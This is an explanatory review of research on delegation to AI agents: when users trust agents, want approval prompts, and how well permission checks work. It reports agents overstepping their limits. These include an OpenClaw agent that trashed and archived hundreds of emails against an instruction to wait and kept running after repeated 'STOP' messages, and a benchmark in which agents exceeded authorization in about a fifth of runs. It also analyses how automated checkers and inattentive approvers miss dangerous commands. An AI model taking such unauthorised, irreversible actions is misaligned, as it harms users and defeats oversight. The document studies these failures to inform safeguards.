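| Write and send an email | Moderate | No | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare offers | Moderate | Yes | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a schedule | Low | Yes | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check a submission | High | No | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

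### How clearly the email stood out

The students' trust in the agent differed significantly between tasks (χ² = 16.08, p = 0.003), as did their wish to be asked (χ² = 34.95, p < 0.001), according to a Friedman test, which compares how each student ranked the tasks. Kendall's W, which measures how far the students' rankings agreed, from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement), was 0.20 for trust and 0.44 for the wish to be asked. The students therefore agreed more about when the agent should ask than about when to trust it.

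The students wanted to be asked about the email significantly more than about any other task, with effect sizes (r) above 0.75, where 0.5 counts as large. They trusted the agent significantly less with the email than with finding the deadline (r = 0.57), comparing offers (r = 0.64) and checking the submission (r = 0.64). Pochampally and colleagues report no significant difference in trust between the email and the schedule. The average gap was similar to those for the other tasks, but the students disagreed more about the schedule.

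The trust results are also less secure than they look. The published p values seem to be about three times the uncorrected ones, which suggests that the researchers corrected for only three comparisons. Correcting for all ten pairs of tasks would raise the value for finding the deadline to about 0.11 and leave the other two close to 0.05. The differences in how much students wanted to be asked would easily remain significant after the stricter correction.

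Ratings of supervision, advance understanding and the wish to check did not differ significantly between tasks. The students apparently cared more about deciding at the moment of sending than about watching the agent closely, though a study of 20 people could miss a moderate difference in supervision.

### What might have lowered trust

Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people set their trust task by task rather than once for the whole agent. They think that trust falls when an action can't be undone and reaches someone else, and that these two properties matter more than the stakes. The submission check had the highest stakes, yet the students trusted the agent with it almost as much as with finding a deadline. Comparing offers had the same stakes as the email, but the students could ignore the agent's recommendation.

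This fits what Lee and See called functional specificity and plausibly explains why a message to a professor is different. But the email task was the only one of the five in which the agent acted outside the student's computer. In the submission task, it only identified a file and looked for missing materials. The researchers labelled that task irreversible because submitting the wrong file might not be undoable, but the student would have submitted it, not the agent. So the comparison is between sending a message and giving advice, which differ in many ways.

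The researchers also set out to vary only privacy, stakes and reversibility, not visibility to other people. Their labels for those three properties cannot explain the result on their own, because the email and the submission check have the same labels for privacy and reversibility, and the submission check has the higher stakes.

The stakes are uncertain too, because the students did not rate them. A clumsy email to a professor may have felt worse than a mistake on an invented assignment that nobody would grade.

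Another possibility is that the agent did the email less well than the other tasks. The students gave the email task their lowest ratings for success (3.70) and usefulness. The other tasks offer weak evidence against this explanation, since the schedule had a lower success rating than the submission check (4.30 against 4.80) but slightly higher trust. The email's success rating may also have been lower because the agent sent it without showing it to the students first. If students had rated the draft before the agent sent it, the researchers could have separated the quality of the text from the decision to send it.

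The fixed order of the tasks is another problem. The email came second, after a harmless search, so it was the first time the students saw this agent act on the outside world. The later tasks may have seemed safer by contrast, or the students may have become used to the agent.

Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge that the email and the submission check differ in several ways, so they claim only that high stakes alone do not produce the reaction they saw to the email. Even this claim holds only if the students felt the submission check was high-stakes.

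The study also can't show whether the students' trust was calibrated, although the paper uses that word, because nobody independently scored the agent's work. If the emails were worse than the agent's other results, lower trust in them was appropriate whether or not the agent could take them back.

### Regretting an acceptable email

All 20 students said it was a risk for the agent to send email without asking, and 18 said they had wanted a preview. Most still considered the email adequate or good. Pochampally and colleagues call this delegation regret, in which the user accepts that the agent did the work competently but regrets that it acted without explicit permission.

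They distinguish delegation regret from two older problems. In a trust violation, the system makes a mistake. In an automation surprise, a term from research on aircraft cockpits, the operator doesn't understand what the system has done or why. A student with delegation regret understands what happened and has no complaint about the email's text.

One student had told OpenClaw to send the email once it was written, but still thought it should have stopped for a review, because "I could have wanted it to include or exclude some particular context." The agent arguably stayed within its instructions, but the student could not have authorised the exact wording before it was written.

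The formula for approval prompts can explain that objection without a new kind of regret. Suppose that reading a draft takes 20 seconds and a bad email leads to 30 minutes of apologies and explanations. Sending the email unread is then worthwhile only if the chance that it is right exceeds 1 − 20/1,800, or about 0.989. Nobody can be that confident after seeing an agent write one email, so a student could be satisfied with the result and still think that sending it unread had been a bad risk.

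Pochampally and colleagues instead argue that the students wanted to keep final authority however competent the agent was. To test this, researchers could convince some users that the agent's emails are almost never wrong. If these users still insist on approving each email, they want something other than protection from errors.

The count of 20 out of 20 probably overstates how widespread the regret was. After each task, the researchers asked for its most confusing or risky aspect, so every student had a reason to name a risk. They also don't report how many students both gave a high success rating and expressed regret. Students who thought the email was poor may only have been complaining about its quality.

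In the scheduling task, eight students had a milder form of the complaint. They were surprised that the agent had saved a file without telling them, though the file was useful and easy to delete. This seems closer to automation surprise. A short notice would have solved it, but a notice comes too late once the agent has sent an email.

The researchers point out that OpenClaw's design contributed to the result, because the version they used sent emails and wrote files without showing them first. Just after this happened, the students rated how much they wanted to be asked. An agent that opened a draft and waited might have produced a much weaker reaction, even though a sent email would have been just as irreversible.

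### An experiment to separate the causes

Pochampally and colleagues call for a factorial experiment, which tests every combination of the properties that might matter. It would vary reversibility and visibility to others independently while keeping the stakes the same. The agent could write the same short text each time and then use it in one of four ways, one for each combination of the two properties.

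| | Only the student sees it | The professor sees it |
|---|---|---|
| **The student can undo it** | Save the text as a new file | Add the text as a comment in a shared document |
| **The student can't undo it** | Overwrite the student's only copy of some notes | Email the text |

The comment is the hardest case to construct, because deleting it doesn't help once the professor has read it. The instructions could say that the professor will not open the document until the next day. A separate group would first rate how bad a mistake would be in each case, and the researchers would adjust the scenarios until the stakes were about equal.

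The researchers would write the text in advance to keep its quality constant and vary the order of the tasks. Half of the participants would see a preview before the agent acted and half would not. Participants would rate how much they wanted the agent to ask, both before and after seeing it act, and would also choose a permission setting for it. The chosen settings could show an increase that the ratings miss, because ratings near the top of a five-point scale have little room to rise.

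To find out whether the two properties reinforce each other, the researchers would calculate

(email − comment) − (overwritten notes − saved file),

using the average wish to be asked in each case. Suppose that the saved file scores 2.5, the comment and the overwritten notes each score 3.5, and the email scores 4.5. The result is 0, which means that each property adds one point on its own. If the first three cases all score 2.5 and the email scores 4.5, the result is 2, and only the combination matters.

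Twenty students would be too few to detect a moderate combined effect. If ratings have a standard deviation of 1.3 and one person's ratings of different cases correlate at 0.3, a study needs about 150 people for an 80 per cent chance of detecting a combined effect of half a point. With 20 people, the effect would have to be about 1.4 points for the same chance of detection. The correlation is a guess, but any likely value would require well over 20 people.

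### Expectations that carry over between tasks

If people set their trust separately for each task, their experience with one task should have little effect on how much they trust the AI on the next. Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju studied a related question in *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*. They had 240 people use the same simulated AI to find grammatical errors, plan a day's travel and answer questions about pictures. The AI's answers were scripted to be right 30 per cent of the time on grammar, 60 per cent on travel and 90 per cent on pictures.

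Each task had ten rounds. In each round, participants answered themselves or let the AI answer, then saw the correct answer and estimated the chance that the AI would be right next time. The researchers balanced the order of the tasks across participants, which Pochampally and colleagues did not do.

People who ended one task with a 10-point higher estimate began the next with an estimate about 3 points higher, or about 4 points in a simpler analysis. Part of this link could reflect lasting differences between optimists and pessimists. However, the AI's actual accuracy on the previous task also predicted the next starting estimate in an analysis without the previous estimate. Optimism is unlikely to explain that result because the order was balanced.

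The same AI did all three tasks, and good performance on one task is some evidence of general ability, so it was reasonable for people to carry some expectations from one task to the next. Biswas and colleagues are too strict in treating this as irrational on the grounds that the tasks were unrelated. The harm comes when people carry over too much, for example by letting an agent send email because it is good at finding files.

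Within each task, people also changed their minds slowly. The researchers had asked them beforehand what they would believe after one right or one wrong answer, and used their replies to calculate how far they should move under Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability. The calculated change after each answer was

(outcome − current estimate) / (n₀ + number of answers seen),

where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and n₀ is the weight of the person's initial belief. Suppose that someone begins at 70 per cent with an n₀ of 9. A wrong first answer should change the estimate by (0 − 0.70)/10, or −7 points. Participants moved about half as far as the formula required, which would leave this person at 66.5 per cent instead of 63.

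These findings do not contradict the student study. Pochampally and colleagues suggest that people may carry over a general opinion of an agent's competence but decide separately how much control to keep. Biswas and colleagues measured beliefs about accuracy, not whether people wanted to be asked, so the two studies are compatible with this idea but don't test it.

Carry-over could also have affected the students' ratings unnoticed. Their trust dropped by 0.8 points from the first task to the email, or 20 per cent of the range of the 1-to-5 scale. If 30 to 43 per cent of that drop had carried over to the next task, trust in the comparison of offers would have been about a quarter to a third of a point lower than otherwise. Nobody can tell whether this happened, because the students all did the tasks in the same order.

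*Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), an earlier study with robots, found that trust carried over more between similar tasks. People who saw a robot succeed at a difficult task trusted it with simpler ones, but seeing it succeed at a simple task did less to increase their trust in it with harder ones. If users reason this way about agents, they would learn little about whether to trust an agent with email from watching it find a file.

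### Which permissions people want to give

A survey of 289 American adults seems at first to conflict with the students' caution about email. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) asked how much of various tasks people would want an AI system to do. Communication ranked second among nine areas of life, just behind travel, with an average of 2.37 on a scale from 0 (none) to 4 (all of it). A quarter of the answers about communication were for the AI to do the entire task, the highest share in any area.

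A task's effect on the well-being of people respondents cared about did not independently predict how much of the task they wanted to hand over. This differs slightly from whether an action reaches someone else, since a routine email reaches its recipient without affecting their well-being. People may also want an agent to do the work but leave the last step to them. One respondent wanted it to find suitable appointment times but to "ask for my approval before confirming any appointment".

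Only 8.8 per cent of the written answers in the survey explicitly mentioned review, approval or similar control. The students had just watched an agent send an email and had been asked about risks, whereas Wheeler and colleagues asked people to imagine how an AI should do the task. The students' wish for approval may therefore be partly a response to seeing an agent act without it.

When an interface offers the choice directly, people seem to prefer that an agent ask before it acts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 35 participants set a standing rule for each of four kinds of action by a simulated assistant, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never". They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, and 31 of the 35 participants chose it for sending or publishing information.

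The students who had set rules then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions that the assistant asked about, or 67 per cent, so choosing "ask" did little to protect many of them. Another group, which had set no rules and decided on every action, approved 40 per cent. The comparison is uncertain because the single researcher who ran the study assigned some of the rule-setters later, without randomisation, and because the rule-setters' own rules determined which prompts they saw.

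In the same study, people evidently considered what harm an action might do, as well as whether it was visible and irreversible. In the group without rules, 30 of 34 people approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only seven approved an unrequested public post saying that the user was travelling, although both actions reach other people and neither can be fully taken back. Those who approved the call may still have wanted to be asked first.

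People make similar distinctions about the data an agent may share. For *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025), Wu, Yang and colleagues recruited 205 people to train an imaginary assistant. For each piece of data, participants chose whether to always share it, share it this time, refuse this time or never share it. They chose "always" in 56 per cent of decisions about entertainment but only 22 per cent of those about finance. For email tools used at work, they chose "always" 28 per cent of the time and "this time" 54 per cent.

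Even a separate setting for each area of life would be too coarse. Within travel, people chose "always" for 44 per cent of requests involving a calendar, but only 18 per cent of those involving cloud storage, where the assistant looked for documents such as passport scans.

These choices are a poor guide to what an agent should be allowed to do. When participants wrongly believed that a task required a piece of data, they shared it about 78 per cent of the time. Wu and colleagues built a model that predicted people's sharing decisions with 85 per cent accuracy, but a model trained on such decisions will also learn to share too much.

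Pochampally and colleagues recommend separate permissions for different kinds of action, so that an agent could, for example, search files freely but always have to ask before sending email. This would avoid the burden described by a participant in the preliminary interviews for *When Should Users Check?*, who would rather do the work than check every step. But users would need to know what each permission covers. *Let the Agent Do It?* proposes that people be able to forbid a whole approach as well as a single action, because an agent may find another way to do what they refused. OpenClaw can also send messages through WhatsApp and Telegram, so a rule that covers only email would leave those routes open. The software around the agent must also enforce any such rule, because a written request may not be enough. In February 2026, an agent ignored a user's instruction to wait.

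## An inbox deleted against instructions, February 2026

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence laboratory, let the AI agent OpenClaw sort a small test inbox for weeks before she gave it her real one. She asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added, "don't action until I tell you to." The agent then moved hundreds of messages to the trash or the archive without asking her.

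The public evidence is Yue's posts on X and her screenshots of the conversation. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* and Hindustan Times' *Meta AI safety researcher recalls moment OpenClaw agent deleted her emails* quote the posts, but neither reports that anyone else examined the agent's logs.

On his weblog, Willison (2026) describes one of the screenshots. At 6 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. Over the next three minutes she wrote "Do not do that", "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", while the agent kept running commands. The commands included comments to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on a "keep list" and to keep looping until everything old was gone. Yue couldn't stop the agent from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini it was running on and killed the processes.

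The loss may have been smaller than the headlines suggested, since people can usually retrieve archived or trashed mail for a while. Neither outlet reports whether Yue got her messages back.

### The cause she gave

Yue concluded that her real inbox "was too huge and triggered compaction", and that the agent lost her instruction in the process. A language model can process only a limited amount of text at once, known as its context window. During a long task, this text includes the user's instructions, the messages the agent has read and the commands it has run. When the window is nearly full, the software compacts the older text by replacing it with a summary, and the model continues from the summary.

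Suppose the window holds 150,000 words and an average email takes up 300. A test inbox of 100 messages takes up 30,000 words, so the instruction to wait stays in the window word for word. An inbox of 2,000 messages takes up 600,000 words, so the software has to compress the text several times. If one summary describes the task as clearing out old mail and omits the instruction to wait, the model has no trace of that instruction from then on.

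Yue's explanation is plausible, but no independent finding supports it. It also doesn't explain why her later messages failed to stop the agent, since they were new and unlikely to have been compressed. Perhaps the software did not pass them to the model until the current series of commands had finished. Yue was also unsure about OpenClaw's standing instructions, which it reads from text files. She had deleted every instruction to "be proactive" that she could find, but wrote that she might have missed one and had not worked that part out yet.

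When Yue asked afterwards whether the agent remembered her instruction, it replied, "Yes, I remember. And I violated it." This reply doesn't disprove her diagnosis, because her question repeated the instruction, and the model could have given the same answer whether or not it still had the original.

### What weeks on a test inbox could show

Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said she had become overconfident because the same workflow had worked on her test inbox. Her trust had some basis, since she started with an inbox where errors would do little harm and moved to her real inbox only after the agent had behaved well, much as Maes expected users of a learning agent to do.

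As with a filter that deletes mail, a short run without errors rules out only fairly high error rates. If an agent makes no errors in n independent trials, the highest error rate p that is still compatible with the record, at 95 per cent confidence, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. If Yue had seen the agent handle 300 test messages correctly, she could have ruled out error rates above about 1 per cent. At that rate, the agent would still mishandle 20 messages in an inbox of 2,000. The calculation also applies only to messages like the ones in the test.

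For the failure Yue experienced, sessions are probably a better unit to count than messages, because an agent that fails to wait can mishandle a whole inbox at once. If she had worked through the 300 messages in 30 sessions, she could have ruled out only failure rates above about 10 per cent per session.

Even that is too generous if compaction was the cause. A small inbox would never have filled the context window, so every session tested whether the agent obeyed an instruction that was still in its context. More such sessions would not have shown how it behaved after compaction removed the instruction.

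Copying a few thousand old messages into the test account might have exposed the problem, but Yue would first have had to suspect that the size of the inbox mattered. To a person, sorting 2,000 messages is the same job as sorting 100, only longer. People in the robot experiments were more cautious about harder tasks, but such caution helps only when people can tell which tasks are harder for the machine.

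### How often agents exceed their authority

In *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents do things their users have not authorised. Their opening example resembles Yue's case. A woman asks an agent which emails she could archive or delete, and it archives and deletes some without being asked to, though she loses nothing important.

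The researchers, from Northeastern University, Carnegie Mellon University and the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill, collected 44 documented cases of agents overstepping. They turned these into 286 tasks, 242 of them variations on the originals. Each task has an instruction, a definition of success and a list of actions the user did not authorise. In one, the user asks the agent to diagnose a programming error and consult a forum, but not to post there from the user's account. Each task also contains some pressure to overstep, such as a vague instruction, a tempting shortcut or a forged approval.

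Zhang and colleagues ran every task with four models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. They used two levels of reasoning effort and three harnesses, the programs that connect a model to its tools. This produced 6,864 runs. Another language model judged each run, and a human checker agreed with its verdict on overstepping in 97 of 100 cases.

Agents exceeded their authority in 19.2 per cent of the runs. The rate ranged from 10.5 per cent for the best combination of model, effort and harness to 26.6 per cent for the worst.

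| Comparison | Runs in which the agent exceeded its authority |
|---|---|
| Low or high reasoning effort | 19.3% or 19.1% |
| Overstepping does direct harm or does none | 17.9% or 20.8% |
| Malicious instructions or ordinary pressure | 17.6% or 23.5% |
| Agent asks the user before finishing or does not | 14.0% or 21.6% |

The differences for effort and harm were not statistically significant, but ordinary pressure misled these agents significantly more often than malicious instructions did (p = 0.002).

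Users who judge an agent by whether it completes the task would miss much of this overstepping. It occurred in 19.1 per cent of the runs in which the agent completed the task, almost the same as the overall rate. Users' experience with a model in one program also may not predict how it behaves in another. GPT-5.6 Sol overstepped in 13.5 per cent of runs in one program and 18.9 per cent in another.

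The researchers also ran 30 of the tasks three times with each of the 24 combinations. The agent overstepped at least once in 24.3 per cent of these 720 sets of three runs. If every run had carried an independent 19.2 per cent risk, the figure would have been about 47 per cent. The published results don't give the risk per run for these 30 tasks, but it was probably similar, because agents succeeded without overstepping about as often as they did on the full benchmark. Overstepping therefore seems to depend heavily on the situation, and an agent that passes a test once will probably pass the same test again. Someone in Yue's position would learn little from repeating sessions with the same test inbox.

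Zhang and colleagues write that a user who delegates five tasks can expect the agent to exceed its authority in one of them, but their study design doesn't support that rate for everyday use. They built the tasks from known failures, put pressure on the agent in every task, included malicious material in 118 of the 286, and deliberately left out access controls that would have blocked the forbidden actions. If only one everyday task in 20 involved such pressure, and agents exceeded their authority only under pressure, they would do so in about 1 per cent of everyday tasks.

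In other respects the benchmark may understate the problem. The judge looked only for actions on each task's list, and the researchers limited runs to five minutes and 35 steps, whereas Yue's agent had a very large inbox to work through. One of the pressures they catalogued is a collection so large that the agent loses an early detail about its limits, but the 19.2 per cent figure also covers other kinds of pressure, and they did not test OpenClaw.

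The lower rate among agents that asked first doesn't prove that asking prevents overstepping, since the agents chose when to ask. In 214 of the 313 runs where an agent both overstepped and asked the user something, it asked only after the first unauthorised action. The user was also simulated and instructed to refuse every unauthorised proposal. Real people are more lenient, as the approvals in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* showed.

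### Instructions and enforced permissions

Yue wanted OpenClaw to suggest actions without taking them, but that limit seems to have existed only as a sentence in the model's context window. In Maxims, the program itself enforced the user's do-it threshold.

An enforced permission works similarly. When the model calls a tool to trash a message, the mail software or the program that runs the tools checks whether the agent has permission and refuses if it doesn't. Compaction can't affect this check, because the permission is not part of the text that the software compresses.

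| | Instruction in the model's text | Permission enforced by software |
|---|---|---|
| What the user can verify | That she gave the instruction, or that a file still contains it | The setting, and what happens when the agent tries the action |
| What is hard to verify | Whether the model still has the instruction and will follow it | Whether the agent can reach the same result another way |
| What it can express | Almost any condition | Usually only whole types of action |

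The user could test a permission by asking the agent to trash one worthless message. If the mail software blocks the attempt because the agent lacks the right, it should also block an attempt to trash the 2,000th message. One blocked attempt is better evidence that the agent can't delete mail than weeks in which it chose to wait.

After the incident, the agent told Yue that it had written a "hard rule" into MEMORY.md requiring it to show a plan and get approval before acting. A rule in a file may survive compaction if the software reloads the file, but the model might still not follow it. Yue's search for leftover "be proactive" lines also shows that it can be hard to know what instructions such files contain.

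The same distinction applies to stopping an agent. Yue's messages from her phone only added text to the model's input and had no effect. Killing the processes worked because it didn't depend on the model following instructions, but she had to reach the computer to do it.

Permissions also have a weakness, since a ban on trashing mail still allows an assistant to mishandle mail in other ways. Anthropic's *Gmail*, a directory page for the mail tools available to its assistant Claude, lists separate tools for marking messages as spam, creating filters, forwarding and sending. A user who blocked only deletion could still miss a message that the assistant had marked as spam.

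### Whether Claude asks before it sends

By late November 2026, whether Claude asked before sending an email depended on its permission mode. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, Claude by default asks for approval before it sends, replies to or forwards a Gmail message. In Auto mode it can do these things without asking, unless an automated check flags the action as risky or the user's organisation requires approval. Anthropic warns that the check can miss risky actions. According to *Choose a permission mode*, a second model does the checking in Anthropic's coding agent, so that safeguard can also make mistakes.

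The exception matters because Auto mode is now often the default. Anthropic announced in an October update to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) that Auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, but it did not list the apps. Many subscribers who have never chosen a mode therefore probably have an assistant that can send mail without asking, yet most of the students who watched OpenClaw send an email wanted to see the email first. Subscribers can switch to Manual mode or, where the option exists, set the sending tool to "Always ask".

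This is harder to learn from the documentation than it should be. At the end of October, Anthropic still described approval before every email as the default, with no exception for Auto mode. At the start of December, it still stated on another page that Claude could only read and search Gmail. Someone who relied on either page could have trusted a limit that no longer applied. It is safer to check the setting in the app, and again after an update.

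## Approving a coding agent's actions: usage data and a test with 1,053 people

Anthropic used an automated check to approve actions in Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs software on a developer's computer, before it used one to decide whether Claude may send an email. Claude Code is comparable to mail filters and office assistants because it acts for its user and, in its original default mode, asks first. A developer who wants it to fix a failing program might get separate prompts to install a package, run a test and delete a folder, and can allow or refuse each one.

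Anthropic can also observe how people respond on a larger scale than any study of mail has. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions with the company's agents, whereas Cramer and colleagues visited 43 people at work. The logs record reliance directly, but they don't record what users thought of the agent or whether it deserved the freedom they gave it.

### Why experienced users approve less

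New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 per cent of sessions. Among people with 750 sessions, the share was over 40 per cent. More experienced people also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9 per cent of turns, compared with about 5 per cent for people with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.

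Anthropic suggests that users gradually came to trust the agent, as Maes had expected of people who watch an agent learn. There is some evidence that the added trust was justified. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on Anthropic employees' hardest tasks doubled, and the number of times they intervened per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. But these users worked for the agent's maker, and a language model judged which tasks succeeded.

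The company also argues that people change how they supervise. Someone who approves every action has little need to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to step in when it goes wrong. A rough calculation shows how much this could explain. Suppose that the interruption rate depends only on whether a session uses automatic approval. If x is the rate with manual approval and y the rate without it, then

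0.8x + 0.2y = 5 and 0.6x + 0.4y = 9,

which gives x = 1 and y = 21. People would have to interrupt 21 per cent of turns when the agent runs freely and only 1 per cent when it asks. That is possible, but the gap is so large that something else probably contributed, such as experienced users attempting harder tasks.

Interruptions are also weak evidence that people are watching for danger. In Anthropic's logs, people most often interrupted to supply missing context or corrections (32 per cent), followed by cases where the agent was slow, stuck or excessive (17 per cent). *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 57 per cent said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed. They mostly intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task (65 per cent), and only 34 per cent named a risky or destructive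 command. A deletion can also finish before anyone has read the command, and Summer Yue saw what her mail agent was doing but could not stop it.

The rise in automatic approval could come from convenience, without any change in trust. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something", which defeated the purpose of using a fast tool. Claude Code also required manual approval by default at the time, so some of the rise may come from users discovering that they could turn on automatic approval.

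The experienced users are also an unusual group. The analysis covered people who had signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it on 18 February 2026, so a person had to average about five sessions a day to reach 750. People who disliked the agent or found it unreliable would have stopped using it before then. If 20 per cent of new users always approved actions automatically and all of them stayed, while only three in eight of the others did, the share approving automatically would rise to 40 per cent without anyone changing their habits.

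Two other findings make this kind of selection plausible. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) reports that when sessions ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code in 19 per cent of them, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for everyone else. Wu and colleagues found that lasting differences between developers explained 27.6 per cent of the variation in how much autonomy they gave their agents, while the type of work explained only 2.1 per cent. The remaining 70 per cent includes each developer's own way of distinguishing between tasks, so this result is consistent with the finding that the students trusted OpenClaw less with email. If some people are generally more willing to delegate, average autonomy will rise when the less willing ones leave.

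To separate these explanations, Anthropic would have to follow the same people from their first session and compare what they stopped checking with how often the agent got it wrong.

### What a 97 per cent approval rate can show

In August 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. The company's earlier engineering post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, put the figure at 93 per cent. Anthropic thinks the high rate suggests many people click without reading, though it grants that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

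The approval rate alone can't show whether a developer's trust is well calibrated. Suppose ten of 10,000 proposed commands are dangerous. One developer refuses all ten, along with 290 harmless commands she doesn't want. Another refuses 300 harmless commands and approves all ten dangerous ones. Both approve 97 per cent of the commands, but the first has a catch rate of 100 per cent and the second has a catch rate of zero. Someone who refused only the dangerous commands would approve 99.9 per cent and, judged by approval rate, look less attentive than either.

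Users treat plans differently, rejecting 39 per cent of those that Claude Code presents for approval, according to Anthropic. In the experiment by He and colleagues, people who could not change the agent's plans trusted nearly nine in ten of them, whether or not the plans were flawed. Developers working on their own projects evidently object more often. But rejecting a plan may just be a way to ask for changes, so the 39 per cent figure doesn't show that they reject the flawed ones.

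People may also care more about plans and find them easier to judge. Anthropic estimates that users make about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do in a session, but only 20 per cent of the decisions about how to do it. A plan describes the work in ordinary language, while most permission prompts show a raw command on a single line, as *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) points out. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a prompt to run "python3 setup.py". The command looks routine, but approving it allows any instructions in setup.py to run.

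Developers' own accounts are better evidence of inattention. In the survey for *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7 per cent said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6 per cent skimmed them and 20.6 per cent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. Researchers call this approval fatigue, a decline in attention as a person answers one prompt after another.

Developers who review an agent's code closely do not necessarily review its actions closely. Wu and colleagues found that 61 per cent of the developers who closely reviewed most or all of the agent's code still often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67 per cent of the other developers, a difference well within chance. Developers who knew of security or privacy problems with agents approved actions without close review more often than those who did not. Their heavier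 use of agents might explain this, but the difference remained when the researchers adjusted for usage.

Many users had also chosen to see fewer prompts. By June 2026, 62 per cent of Claude Code's users had at some point switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that 80 involved users who had let the agent act without asking.

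### A dangerous command among routine ones

To measure how often users catch dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research company and had them work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. At one point in each session, the text of a routine permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did not run the dangerous command, because only the text on the screen had changed.

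The testers refused the command in 143 cases (13.6 per cent). Anthropic also gave the same commands to auto mode's checker, which blocked 937 (89 per cent). The published figures are enough to work out how the two sets of decisions overlapped.

| | Checker blocked it | Checker allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Tester refused it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Tester approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
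| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The gap is too wide to be due to chance. The table also shows that if either the testers or the checker could have stopped a command, together they would have stopped 943, only six more than the checker alone.

Testers refused 14.6 per cent of the commands that the checker blocked but only 5.2 per cent of those it allowed, a lower rate than one would expect if people and the checker missed commands independently. Some commands were apparently harder for both to catch, so a person who clicks through prompts is a poor backup for the checker.

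The testers refused about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. Approval fatigue is the obvious explanation, but people who click quickly also get through more prompts, so the late commands may have reached a less careful group. Anthropic does not report whether it timed each swap at random, which would affect how reliable the comparison is.

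Two other omissions matter more for the checker's score. Anthropic does not report how many different dangerous commands it used. If it used only nine, a checker that always blocked eight and never blocked the ninth would also have scored 89 per cent, and the result would depend heavily on which nine they were. Anthropic also does not report what share of safe commands the testers and the checker refused in this test, which matters because a checker that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent.

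The engineering post partly fills the second gap. An earlier version of the checker, tested on 10,000 actions from the daily work of Anthropic's staff, wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of the harmless ones. It therefore did not achieve its catch rate by blocking indiscriminately, at least on that company's kind of work.

### Whether people do better elsewhere

Anthropic published the test to justify making auto mode the default. The numbers may still be accurate, but the company had commercial reasons to want fewer interruptions, and it chose the commands, the task and the comparison.

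The testers also had little to lose by approving a deletion in someone else's test environment, whereas a developer might check a command more carefully if it could destroy a month of her own work. But the testers knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. The text of the announcement calls them professional testers, but its chart caption, which Willison quotes, calls them developers. How well they could recognise a dangerous command depends on which description is right.

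Catch rates in other experiments were much higher. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers each to approve or deny 12 actions by an agent that handled email, documents and purchases. Half of the actions broke a restriction the user had set, such as a rule to send an auditor only the totals of some invoices. One group saw a short description of each action. Another group saw the restriction, the history of the file and a sentence stating what the action would do, for instance that the attachment contained the raw invoice data.

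| Experiment | Wrong or dangerous actions | Catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, ordinary permission prompt | One per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 6 of 12 | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues, consequence stated | 6 of 12 | 75.8% |
| *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, decision on every action | 7 of 18 | About 60% |

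The tasks differ too much for a direct comparison, but two differences probably matter. In the other experiments, a third to a half of the actions were wrong, so participants soon learned to expect errors. Anthropic's testers met one dangerous command among many safe ones, which is closer to real use. Participants in the other experiments also had only to judge actions, whereas Anthropic's testers were trying to get coding done.

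An automated reviewer doesn't always outperform people either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, about 54 per cent of the overreach was blocked in the group where a model reviewed the agent's actions, slightly less than in the group where people decided on every action themselves. With about 40 people in a group, that difference could easily be chance. Still, the result suggests that Anthropic's finding depends on its own checker and on how inattentive its testers were.

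The figures from Hossain and colleagues suggest that better prompts could help, but the fuller display doubled the median decision time, from 16 to 33 seconds, and people approved slightly fewer legitimate actions. At that pace, a developer who answers 100 prompts a day would spend 55 minutes on them. Most of the improvement came from showing people more information. The researchers could not establish that stating the consequence worked better than a complete log of the same facts.

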